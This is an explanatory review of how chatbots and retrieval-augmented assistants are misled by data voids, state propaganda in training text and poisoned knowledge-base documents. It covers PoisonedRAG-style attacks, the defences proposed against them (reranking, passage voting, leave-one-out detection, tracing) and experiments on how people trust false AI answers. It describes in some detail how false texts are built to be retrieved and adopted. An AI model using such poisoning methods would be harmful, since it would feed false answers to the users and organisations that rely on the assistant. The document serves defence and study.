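*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research on search engines to describe other ways to create a void. Propagandists can publish within hours of a shooting, before officials release any information. They can take over an old term that reliable writers no longer use, or invent a new one, such as "crisis actors" for people supposedly pretending to be victims of mass shootings. They can also promote a loaded version of a question that reliable sources have only answered in neutral terms. In each case, a search for those particular words finds little reliable text, even though the public may care a great deal about the subject.

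Alyukov and colleagues tested whether data voids or the volume of Pravda content better explained why chatbots cite the Pravda network. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, four of which used the links to support a false claim. All 34 came from narrow questions that closely matched particular false stories. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced no such links in 96 answers.

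The team concluded that the links reflected gaps in information, not manipulation. The evidence only partly supports this. Pravda sites did not turn up in answers about well-known claims, as they should have if flooding the web had worked in general. But a network that publishes a story nobody else has covered both creates the gap and fills it, so the same links can reflect both a gap and manipulation. The test was also small, with 13 questions on a single day. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, 17 did not use a Pravda link, and the test could not establish whether those claims came from training or from other web pages.

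Guerra and colleagues constructed 56 voids, published a single page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the subjects. The planted material appeared in 31% of answers, or 42% when the page was on a site that search engines could find more easily. Only 26.8% of the material that the systems used or cited came with a warning. The first two rates count every appearance, so some of those answers may have treated the claim with doubt. The results still suggest that a propagandist who picks an obscure enough subject may need only one page, not 3.6 million articles.

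### Why published fact-checks matter

The chatbots in NPR's test did far better than those that described bixonimania as a real disease, probably because someone had already checked the claims in NPR's test. NewsGuard's researchers had written a fact-check of each of the 15 stories, and other journalists had covered the events behind many of them. A search for bixonimania could find only the hoax.

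The preprint *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected 93% of the false stories that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked and 76% of the rest. Overall, they repeated the story in only 3% of 2,268 answers, but another 16% left it unclear whether the story was true.

Fact-checks may not account for the whole 17-point difference. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which other journalists also cover, so the models had more text with accurate information about those stories to learn from. The models did echo the wording of corrections published in time for training, which is some direct evidence that the fact-checks helped. Randomly choosing which fabrications to debunk, then testing later models on all of them, would show how much the fact-checks contributed.

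The 16% also helps explain why published failure rates vary so much. Alyukov's team counted only answers that supported the false claim as failures and found a rate of 5%, while NPR also counted muddled answers and found about 25%. Much of that gap may come from how each treated vague answers, which don't state the falsehood but don't help a reader reject it either.

The stories NPR tested all had fact-checks, so its result may not apply to the first hours of a story, when people are most likely to search for it. NewsGuard reported in 2025 that chatbots had become more prone to repeating falsehoods during breaking news, according to Axios. To test this, researchers could ask a chatbot the same question every hour after a false story first appears and record when the answers change.

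### The language of the question

NPR asked all its questions in English, a language with unusually plentiful reliable reporting. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard on ten false pro-China claims in English and Mandarin. When asked neutral and leading questions, the chatbots repeated the claims in 24% of their English answers and 33% of their Mandarin ones.

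When asked in English about the false claim that millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence for it. When asked in Mandarin, it confirmed the claim and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. In both languages, chatbots also did worse on claims about Taiwan than on claims about the West, probably because few international outlets cover Taiwanese local news.

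ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection were exceptions to the average, doing worse in English than in Mandarin. The audit also tested only ten claims and included some old versions of products, such as Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0. The country where a chatbot was developed may matter as well. Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) reports that in another NewsGuard audit, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time.

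Search results in Mandarin explain part of the difference, but language also matters when a model answers from what it learned in training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues examined a large public collection of training text. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64%) shared distinctive wording with material the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

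The team then trained Llama 2, an older model from Meta, further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of cases. Commercial models showed the pattern expected from this experiment. Nine people compared pairs of their answers to the same question without knowing which language each answer came from, and rated the Chinese one as more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3% of cases. When the team repeated its audits on current models in 2026, every model still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese.

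In a broader comparison of 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is only a correlation, and people in those countries may write about their governments differently for other reasons. The Llama experiment is better evidence of cause because the researchers changed only the training text. Neither result is about false claims specifically, since an answer can favour a government without stating anything untrue.

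A government can also have this influence without thinking about AI. China's state media write mainly for Chinese readers, and developers collect their articles along with other web text. Removing a few propaganda sites, as the developers of TildeOpen did with the Pravda network, would not remove this influence.

The language a model was adapted for is a poor guide to how it will answer questions about disputed political claims. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four freely available models, built on the same base model but adapted for different languages, on ten disputed claims about Russia's war in Ukraine. The model adapted for Ukrainian was the weakest at resisting Russian disinformation when the questions were in Russian, while the one adapted for Russian rejected it most strongly. A Ukrainian ministry that chose a Ukrainian model for its political reliability would still have to test it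 in Russian.

### Asking for a second look

Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, Bothell, recommends following up a chatbot's first answer by asking it to look at the evidence and sources and then summarise them. He told NPR that the second answer is usually better and that the extra step is almost always worth the effort. His advice comes from extensive experience testing these tools, but NPR did not measure the effect. Repeating the 30 questions with his follow-up would show how many failures it corrects and whether it spoils any correct answers.

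The advice makes sense for false-premise questions. If someone asks why Ukraine bombed a monastery, a chatbot can offer an explanation without considering whether the bombing happened. The follow-up shifts the subject to the evidence. It also avoids telling the chatbot that its first answer was wrong, which could lead it to abandon a correct one.

Sceptical wording in the original question seems to help less. Guerra and colleagues found that it only slightly reduced how often planted pages appeared and slightly increased the number of warnings, though their test could have missed a moderate effect. Questions that encouraged a broad search, including newer sources, made planted material more likely to appear. In a data void, where few reliable sources cover a topic, a broader search can turn up the propagandist's page.

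Asking a chatbot to check again is therefore most useful when a correction exists but the first answer missed it. The correction may be in another language. Caulfield recalls a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish, and the chatbot found the debunking and summarised it for him. Someone who asks in Mandarin about the Taiwanese petition could likewise ask the chatbot to check reports in English. In English, Mistral's chatbot had found no credible evidence that the petition had millions of signatures.

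## Poisoned documents in an organisation's own knowledge base

An organisation can shield its assistant from state propaganda and most planted web pages by connecting it only to the organisation's own documents, which companies often call a knowledge base. Staff might ask such an assistant how to claim expenses, and customers might ask how long they have to return a product.

A private collection is safer than the web only if the organisation controls what goes into it. A retailer's collection, for example, may include documents from employees, suppliers and a public wiki that an engineer copied in to cover general questions. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. An assistant that searches email is even more exposed, because an attacker can add a document to its collection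 just by sending the victim a message (Levi, 2026, *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*).

### From injected misinformation to PoisonedRAG

An early study, *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (2021), measured the danger by mixing fake passages into a million genuine ones from Wikipedia. Paid workers wrote some of the fakes by changing details such as times, places and reasons, and a language model generated the rest. The study then tested five reading systems, similar to those Jia and Liang had misled with one added sentence, on SQuAD questions. The systems answered from the passages that a keyword search retrieved.

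Fakes aimed at the test questions did more damage than a larger number of untargeted ones. About 40,000 fakes made without any particular question in mind, or 4% of the collection, lowered the share of exactly correct answers by about 22% relative to a clean collection. About 10,000 fakes that changed the answers to the test questions lowered it by 53%. Using a better search engine, a trained model called ColBERT, did not help. With it, the strongest reader answered 67.5% of questions correctly on the clean collection but only 28.9% on the one with targeted fakes, about the same as with the keyword search.

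Zou and colleagues applied the idea to RAG systems built on large language models and set out two conditions for success. The search must fetch the false text for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the text must then lead the model to give the false answer (the generation condition). These correspond to exposure and adoption. Each of their texts therefore repeated the question, which made the text easy to find, and then stated the false answer as fact in about 30 words.

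The researchers added five such texts per question to collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts and tested 100 questions from each of three sets. Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of them. Without the added texts, it answered 70% to 83% correctly. Texts that only repeated the question produced the false answer at most 6% of the time, which confirms that getting a text retrieved is not enough to change the answer. Texts with only the false statement produced it 57% to 100% of the time, depending on the question set. An ordinary document containing an honest mistake could therefore have much the same effect.

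The 97% figure comes from a setup that strongly favours the attacker. The system fetched five passages per question, and on average 4.8 of them were the attacker's, so the model had almost no true text to work from. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) tried the same method with one planted text per question, a smaller collection and a different model, Llama-2-7B. The false answer appeared in 64% of replies, and a stricter judge found that the model endorsed it in 48%.

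Qian also varied the size of the collection, using a new attack with more natural text. The attack's success rate fell from 60% with 100,000 passages to 42% with 21 million. A larger collection therefore weakens the attack only slowly, and most organisations have far fewer than 21 million passages. About 18% of the failures occurred because the model answered with a well-known fact from its training, such as the speed of light. Training probably doesn't protect answers about a retailer's returns policy in this way, because the model is unlikely to have learned the policy.

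### What splitting and reranking change

Zou's main tests passed short texts straight from the search to the model. Deployed systems usually split long documents into chunks and then rerank the chunks. Either step might stop a false text.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested the effect of splitting documents and reranking the pieces, using six language models and three question sets. PoisonedRAG succeeded 84% to 93% of the time with a plain search, but only 12% to 17% with splitting and reranking. They explain that splitting can separate the words that match the question from the sentence with the false answer. A reranker then scores each piece by how well it answers the question on its own, so these fragments score poorly.

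This explanation works better for long documents than for Zou's original texts. Nie and colleagues used pieces of 128 to 512 characters, and a 30-word text plus a question would fit whole into the largest. Reranking may therefore account for more of the drop than splitting. When the team wrote new texts in which every piece made sense by itself and answered the question, the attack's success rate stayed between 89% and 96% with both splitting and reranking in place.

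Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found a smaller benefit. They trained two rerankers on 1,000 clean examples from the same subject area, without showing them any attacks. They also describe adding the question to every candidate text before reranking, so that a text gains no advantage by repeating it. On one question set, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 73% to between 32% and 35%. They then had a language model write plain, authoritative paragraphs that began with the false answer, and changed a few characters to raise their scores. These texts succeeded about 72% of the time. Without the character changes, which require access to a reranker, they succeeded 63% to 67% of the time.

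Qian tested a small, ready-made reranker on the more natural texts, with one per question.

| Study and type of false text | Success without a reranker | Success with a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17%, with splitting |
| Nie and colleagues, self-contained pieces | 90–96% | 89–96%, with splitting |
| Yang and colleagues, PoisonedRAG | 73% | 32–35% |
| Yang and colleagues, authoritative paragraphs with adjusted characters | 82% | 71–72% |
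| Qian, natural text, one per question | 57.5% | 46.8% |

The studies disagree about how much a reranker helps against PoisonedRAG, and they differ too much in models, rerankers and splitting to identify a single cause. But they agree that well-written false texts mostly get past the reranker. A reranker estimates whether a passage answers the question, and a false passage can answer it very well. If an employee changes "30 days" to "90 days" on the retailer's returns page, the page is still clear and relevant, so a reranker is likely to rank it highly.

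Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured only how often poisoned documents appeared in search results, but they used collections closer in size to an organisation's own, with 5,183 scientific documents in one and 3,633 medical documents in the other. For each of 623 questions, they added five documents that repeated the question, about 0.1% of the collection. At least one of the five reached the top ten results for 82% to 100% of the questions, depending on the search method and collection. Adding a single document was almost as effective. With a combined search method, it reached the top ten for 100% of the scientific questions and 89% of the medical ones.

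The attacker did not need to know the exact question. For long scientific questions, documents containing two randomly chosen words from the question reached the top ten 39.5% of the time, and documents containing four did so 89.5% of the time. Staff and customers ask many predictable questions, so an attacker could easily guess a few of the words.

Another kind of reranking, which favours variety among the results, did not reduce exposure in this test. It can drop some near-duplicates but still keeps one of the planted documents. Sung and colleagues also tried rejecting any document that contained nearly all of a question's words. This stopped every document that repeated the full question. But on the medical collection, even with no attack, it halved a standard score for how well the search ranks relevant documents, from 0.267 to 0.134. The medical questions had only about two or three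 usable words each, so many good documents probably contained all of them.

Keyword search gave opposite results in two studies. In Sung's test, it put the planted documents in the top ten for 88% to 100% of the questions. In *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026), the attack success rate against it was at most 1.1%. Sung's documents repeated the question, while those in *RAGuard* were rewrites of genuine documents that kept most of the original keywords and gained no advantage from them. Keyword search wasn't a practical defence in *RAGuard*, though, because it found the right document for only 7% of the questions.

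All these studies used public text, such as Wikipedia and web pages, and mostly questions with short factual answers. None tested a company's real documents, where several departments may describe the same rule in different words. The language models they used are also no longer current. The results are better evidence about which defences fail than about how often an attack on a particular organisation would succeed.

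### Taking a vote among the passages

A different defence limits how much any one passage can affect the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a version called RobustRAG. In its simplest form, the model answers the question several times, using one passage at a time, and the software returns the most common answer. A false passage can change only one of these answers, however persuasive it is.

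Suppose the retailer's assistant fetches eight passages about returns. Seven give the answer "30 days", and one, from an old leaflet, gives "14 days". An attacker who wants customers to hear "14 days" does best by altering passages that support the right answer, because each alteration moves a vote from "30 days" to "14 days". Two alterations make the vote 5 to 3, so the right answer still wins. Three make it 4 to 4, and four make it 3 to 5. The right answer is safe as long as its original lead, here 6 votes, is more than twice the number of altered passages.

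Xiang and colleagues' certificate, the calculation that proves an answer safe, gives the same result by counting only the untouched passages. The lead among them must be larger than the number of malicious passages. With two malicious passages, the worst untouched vote is 5 to 1, so the lead of 4 is large enough. With three, the worst vote is 4 to 1, and the lead of 3 is too small to guarantee the answer.

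The paper's main analysis assumes that the attacker adds passages instead of altering existing ones. Added passages push the lowest-ranked ones off the list, so the result depends on which passages rank lowest. If the old leaflet ranked last, three added passages would push out the leaflet and two passages that support "30 days". The vote among the remaining original passages would be 5 to 0 for "30 days", so the right answer would be safe even against three added passages.

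Counting votes is harder when answers are free text, because "30 days" and "You have thirty days" are the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. It discards keywords whose count falls below a threshold and has the model write a final answer from the rest. To certify the result, the software works out which keywords an attacker could push over the threshold, generates the answer for every combination of them, and takes the worst. If there are more than 15 such keywords, it offers no guarantee. Another version adds up the model's probabilities for each next word across the passages, which works better for long answers.

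On a set of questions about recent events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly with no attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. It guaranteed a correct answer to 38% of the questions, even against an attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked. An attacker might have been able to change the answers to the other 33% that it answered correctly. The tests mostly assumed one malicious passage among ten. In tests with real attacks, including PoisonedRAG, RobustRAG lowered the attacks' success rates from over 90% to about 10%.

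The certificate counts passages rather than authors, so an employee who wrote four of the eight passages about returns could force a tie even if all eight had originally agreed. Splitting documents into passages makes this worse, because several of the fetched passages, each with its own vote, can come from one long document.

Yang and colleagues tested defences against an attacker whose false texts made up most of the retrieved passages. They added five false texts per question to a system that passed five passages to the model, and about 4.2 of those passages were false even after reranking. RobustRAG lowered the attack's success rate only from 72.2% to 69.2%. This is consistent with its guarantee, which Xiang and colleagues give only when useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones. TrustRAG, a defence that looks for suspicious clusters of similar passages, lowered the rate to 48%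 in the same test. However, Nie and colleagues' self-contained texts still succeeded 68% to 79% of the time against TrustRAG.

An organisation could allow only one vote per author or per original document. It usually knows who edited each file, unlike a company that searches the open web. But voting also requires several independent sources for the same fact, and a well-run knowledge base may not have them. If the returns policy is on one page, as it ideally should be, a single false page is enough to tie the vote. Keeping more copies wouldn't help, because five forgotten copies of last year's policy would outvote the current one even without an attacker.

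Qian's results may reflect this shortage of useful passages. Each question had only one false text, yet voting among five passages lowered the attack's success rate only from 57.5% to 38.2%. Many of the other passages probably didn't contain the answer and so could not outvote the false one. With ten passages, the rate was 31.4%. Adding reranking and a second search method lowered it to 21.3%, but the system took 11 times as long.

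RobustRAG takes longer because it answers the question repeatedly. Yang and colleagues measured 25.3 minutes per 100 questions with RobustRAG and 3.4 minutes without a defence, or about 15 seconds per question instead of 2. Processing the passages in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

Separating the passages can also make answers worse. If one page gives the returns period and another excludes sale items, neither alone answers a question about a discounted coat. RobustRAG can put passages into small groups to help with this, but then there are fewer votes, and one false passage can spoil its whole group's answer.

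### Finding a false document

Staff could check documents before adding them to the collection. In Qian's study, ten people with experience in language research rated 600 documents. They found 57% of the PoisonedRAG texts suspicious, 15% of Qian's more natural texts and 7% of the genuine documents. The reviewers rated how plausible the texts seemed and did not check the facts. It matters who does the checking, because the manager responsible for returns would probably notice a wrong returns period immediately.

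RAGuard, the system that Kumar and colleagues built, looks for a false passage each time somebody asks a question. The model first answers from all the fetched passages, then answers again with each passage left out in turn. Each passage receives the score

A = (1 − s) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔH).

Here s is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and ΔH is how much the model's uncertainty falls without it. A high score means the passage changed the answer a lot and made the model less certain. RAGuard removes the passage with the highest score and answers again. With five passages, finding the one to remove takes six answers instead of one.

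In a collection where 10% of the test examples were poisoned, this lowered the attack success rate from 10.1% to zero. Training the search model to rank false documents lower reduced the rate only to 7.2%. The drop to zero is less impressive than it looks because the attacks were weak to begin with and each condition had at most 190 questions open to attack, which left at most about 19 successful attacks to stop. Kumar and colleagues did not test RAGuard on PoisonedRAG and describe doing so as a priority for future work.

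The score can fail when two false documents agree, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged and so neither looks suspicious. A genuine passage can also look suspicious if it is the only source of an important fact, because removing it changes the answer so much. For the retailer, that passage could be the only current page about returns. The second half of the score is supposed to distinguish genuine passages like this from false ones, but a confident false statement may not make the model any less certain.

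Levi's method can check documents before anyone asks about them. A model summarises a small set of documents, and a statistical test compares the summary with summaries of sets known to be genuine. The test uses the summary's wording, the model's uncertainty and its internal activity. Of 2,496 sets contaminated with PoisonedRAG texts, the test missed 486, or 19.5%. Knowing the attacker's target question did not reduce the number missed, which is useful because an organisation rarely knows that question.

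Levi calls the study preliminary and did not measure how often the method flags genuine documents. Without that number, a detection rate of about 80% is hard to interpret, since a detector that flagged everything would catch every attack. Even a low rate of false alarms could be a problem. At 2%, an organisation with 50,000 genuine documents would have 1,000 false alarms to check, probably to find a handful of poisoned documents. The method also needs genuine documents on the same subject for comparison, and the organisation may not know which of its documents are genuine.

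### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Other methods start from a wrong answer that someone has reported. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a system that records each question, its answer and the exact passages the model received. After a report, the system hides a suspicious stretch of text in the recorded passages and has the model answer again. If the wrong answer disappears, that stretch probably caused it. The system repeats this with other stretches until it has narrowed down the source.

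Finding the exact words matters because the rest of the passage may be correct and useful. If somebody changed one number on the returns page, deleting the whole page would also remove the address for returns and the rules for damaged goods. Leaving the page online while staff investigate would keep misleading customers. Once the retailer knows which words are false, it can correct them and use the file's edit history to find out who changed them. The history may also show that the change was a typing error, which tracing alone can't distinguish from an attack.

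Cui and Liu tested the method on two question sets, five kinds of attack and six language models. They found that, of the methods they compared, it best balanced finding the false text with not flagging too much of the text around it. The method only examines text that the model received for the reported question, so it does not find other false documents in the collection. Like RAGuard, it may also work poorly when two documents support the same false answer, because hiding one of them does not change the answer.

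The method also relies on detailed records and on someone reporting the error. A customer told "90 days" has no reason to complain until the shop refuses the return, perhaps two months later. The retailer must still have the record of that conversation, and by then the assistant may have given many other customers the same answer.

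## What people do with a manipulated answer

A wrong answer about warfarin and ibuprofen causes harm only if someone takes the tablets. Some people act on such answers, like the travellers who called false support numbers, but individual cases don't show how often this happens. Researchers have therefore given wrong AI answers to volunteers and recorded what the volunteers concluded. These experiments end with the volunteer's answer or stated intention, so they measure belief better than action.

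### Decisions made with a false answer on the page

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, asked 261 people one of three medical questions: whether antioxidants help female subfertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction (a pulling treatment) helps lower back pain. Everyone could search the web freely. One group saw only ordinary links. A second also saw an AI summary that gave the wrong answer whenever someone searched for a direct answer. A third saw the same false summary beside a chatbot that coached them in checking sources but would not answer the medical question.

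| What people saw | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 7) | Opened at least one result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary links | 65.9% | 5.33 | 85.2% |
| False AI summary and links | 43.2% | 5.27 | 64.2% |
| False AI summary, links and coaching chatbot | 52.2% | 5.08 | 42.4% |

Without the coach, the false summary lowered the share of correct answers by 22.7 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 37 points. That is roughly a third of the people who would otherwise have been right. People who saw the false summary were about as confident as those who saw only links.

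The effect probably depended on the question. Across all groups, 89.4% correctly answered that melatonin helps, although about two-thirds of participants were in groups with the false summary. Only 41.7% were right about antioxidants and 32.6% about traction, neither of which helps. People may lean towards "yes". When the first result they clicked had a preview with a clear yes or no, the answer was "yes" 96.9% of the time. If so, it is easier to mislead people into trying a useless treatment than to talk them out of a useful one.

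No group in the previous experiment saw a correct summary, so it doesn't show whether AI summaries help or harm people overall. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, tested both honest and dishonest help. They asked 917 people in the United States and Britain questions about short news and history videos. Some people had only the videos, and others could also ask an AI assistant with access to the videos. For some of those with the assistant, it was honest for two rounds and then gave plausible but false answers in the third.

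Among people who had not watched the relevant part of the video, the honest assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 percentage points, while the dishonest one lowered it by 29 to 32 points, to around 20%. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 throughout. The dishonest assistant lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points among people who had watched the relevant part. They had chosen to watch, so they may have been more careful in general, but seeing the evidence probably explains much of the difference.

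Relying on the assistant had been sensible for two rounds, and participants had no warning that this had changed. Someone using a chatbot that is usually right but has just retrieved a planted page is in a similar position. A few people became suspicious. With the shortest videos, people asked the assistant and then checked the video for 7.9% of answers when the assistant was honest and 15.7% when it was dishonest. With longer videos, the figures were 9.9% and 13.8%.

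Møller and colleagues describe a study by Spatharioti and others in which people researched consumer products using either AI search or ordinary search. Those with AI search finished faster and were about as accurate when the AI was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), they tended to accept the first answer, even on difficult tasks where accuracy was low. Good average results can therefore hide the greater damage done by occasional wrong answers.

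### Following poor medical advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed people medical questions from an online service, each with an answer from either a doctor or GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Four physicians had sorted the AI answers by accuracy. In the main comparison, 96 people rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each answer and how likely they would be to follow it, without knowing who had written it.

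Participants rated their trust in low-accuracy AI answers at 4.06, compared with 3.85 for doctors' answers and 4.26 for high-accuracy AI answers. Their willingness to follow the advice scored 3.85, 3.68 and 4.00, in the same order, and these differences could be due to chance. Participants apparently could barely tell weak advice from sound advice.

The study's findings are less alarming than its title suggests. The doctors' answers were brief and sometimes badly typed, which may have lowered their scores. An answer counted as low-accuracy even if three physicians rated it "maybe" and the fourth "yes", so some of these answers were doubtful rather than dangerous. The participants also only imagined being patients, and someone in pain might be more careful or more eager to believe an answer.

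### Citations that few people open

Source links are meant to let readers check an answer, but they also make readers trust it more before they have checked. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) gave 4,927 American adults AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as vaccines, inflation and gun control. Adding reference links raised average trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing one of the links with a broken or irrelevant one did not detectably change trust.

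The increase of 0.09 points is real but tiny, so the links alone did not persuade many doubters. More importantly, people did not react to the bad link, even though they spent about six seconds longer on each answer with references. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, likewise found that citations increased trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because checking exposed the bad citations or because people who already had doubts were more likely to check.

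Outside the laboratory, few people check an AI answer against its sources. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. People opened a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these pages, compared with 15% of pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one.

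The 1% figure is slightly too low because the researchers counted only the first three cited links. Many searches also need no checking, and a reader can check an overview by opening an ordinary result. The records alone can't show that overviews caused the drop in clicks, since the searches that show overviews differ in kind from those that don't. But *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes a two-week field experiment in which Agarwal and Sen also found a large drop among 1,000 users. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, put the drop at 38%.

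In Bink and colleagues' experiment, nearly two-thirds of the people who saw only the false summary opened a result, a far larger share than in the browsing records. They had a question to answer and knew they were in a study. The experiment may therefore understate how often a false summary misleads people who are searching casually, though such people may also have less reason to act on it.

### What a supported claim proves

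Xu and colleagues also measured how often the cited pages support AI Overviews. They sent 55,393 trending searches to Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026, divided the overviews into 98,020 claims, and had a language model compare each claim with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For 4.1% of claims, the pages contradicted the claim or each other, and for the other 7.0% they did not address it. Human reviewers checked a sample of 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

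Some of the 7.0% may have been supported, because the researchers could not read cited pages on YouTube, Reddit and other social platforms. Unsupported claims can also be true. About half of the searches were about sport, so the result may not apply to medical questions.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much weaker support in health answers. They put 3,610 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. They corrected this estimate because their checking software was stricter than human reviewers. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one overview, Google told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages advised. The two audits used different checking software and divided answers differently,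 so the subject alone does not explain the gap between their results.

Neither audit measured manipulation, and an overview that repeats a planted page can score perfectly on source support. If a page falsely claims that a supplement has no side effects and the overview repeats this accurately, the cited page supports the claim. Agnoli and colleagues found that how well the sources supported an overview was unrelated to its medical accuracy. Oumi, the company behind their checking software, tested overviews on factual questions with known answers. Even in overviews that gave the wrong answer, the cited pages supported about half of the claims. Google called that test flawed and unrepresentative of real searches, according to TechSpot. This objection affects the error rate much more than the point that a false answer can have a supporting source.

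### When the cited page contains the falsehood

A reader who opens a cited link can catch a citation that the model invented, because the page is missing or is about something else. If an attacker planted the page, the reader finds the same claim there, often with more detail, and may become more confident in it. Opening the link shows that the system copied the page correctly, not that the claim is true.

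Reading the page still helps if it shows who wrote it, as with Germain's hot-dog ranking or a company's list of the best software. A hacked university page that lists a false phone number may only reassure the reader. A planted forum comment is in between, because the reader can see that one anonymous person wrote it but may also see others agreeing.

A better check is to leave the cited page and see what independent sources say about the claim, which teachers of digital literacy call lateral reading. Lateral reading would not have exposed bixonimania before journalists reported the hoax, and it takes effort. *Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google gave a median of 10 to 12 citations in their English answers to mental health questions, and few people will investigate that many publishers to answer one question.

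These experiments used broken, irrelevant or random links, so they did not directly test how a link to a planted page affects trust. Such a link would probably raise trust at least as much as a random one, because it looks relevant and would pass a quick check.

### Doubting sound answers

Manipulation can also harm people who never receive a false answer. If they hear that strangers can plant text in chatbots' answers, they may stop believing correct answers too. The man with the bad back might then ignore an accurate warning about ibuprofen. *The Decision to Verify* says this kind of underreliance is understudied and may be as harmful as overreliance.

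The experiments described here provide only weak, indirect evidence of this effect, because none told people about manipulation and then measured whether they rejected sound answers. Some tested how people respond when they know an answer comes from AI. Li and Aral showed people identical text as either an AI answer or an ordinary search result. People were slightly less willing to share the AI version, by 0.14 points out of seven. They also trusted it 0.04 points less, but that difference did not hold up in a further statistical check.

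In another experiment from the medical study, Shekar and colleagues found that participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers less when they were labelled "AI" than when they were labelled "Doctor". The label made no significant difference to trust in low-accuracy answers. Knowing that AI was involved therefore seemed to reduce trust in good answers without protecting people from bad ones. With only 100 participants, however, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on trust in the low-accuracy answers.

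Even a small loss of trust could matter because most answers are not manipulated. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 answers are manipulated, and a general warning leads people to reject half of these but also 5% of the sound ones. They would avoid 5 manipulated answers and lose about 50 sound ones. The warning could still be worthwhile if the manipulated answers would have cost people their savings and the sound ones were only about film trivia. But a warning on every answer needs a much stronger justification than a warning only on answers about bank logins or drug doses.

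### Marking doubtful passages and showing the evidence

A more precise warning marks only the doubtful parts of an answer. Li and Aral highlighted claims in orange when they found conflicting evidence online. Some versions also highlighted well-supported claims in green. Overall, highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points. Answers with only orange highlighting were trusted 0.34 points less than those with both colours, so the orange-only version probably caused most of the drop in trust.

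According to the paper's summary, highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. The experiment can't establish this, because every highlighted answer included some orange, so it never tested green alone. Participants also rated each answer as a whole, so it is unclear whether they doubted only the marked claims or also the sound ones next to them. They spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer, which suggests that some relied on the colours instead of checking.

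A general notice was even less effective. One group read Google's explanation of how AI search works, including its limitations. Reading it did not change trust on average, and it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. Google also praised the system's safeguards in the explanation, so a plain warning might have a different effect.

Showing people the evidence seems more promising. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI answers that contained known errors. Those shown relevant passages from the source judged the answers about as well as those given the full document, and faster. An AI-written explanation of whether the source supported the answer also saved time, but it led people to rely on the AI too much and made them less accurate.

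*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a chatbot that analyses data. Each citation opened a window showing the steps and results behind a claim. People tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation, and incorrect claims as less accurate. These citations are better than a warning that lowers trust in all claims. The paper also cites earlier work by Kim and others suggesting that people rely less on wrong answers when they notice inconsistencies in the explanation.

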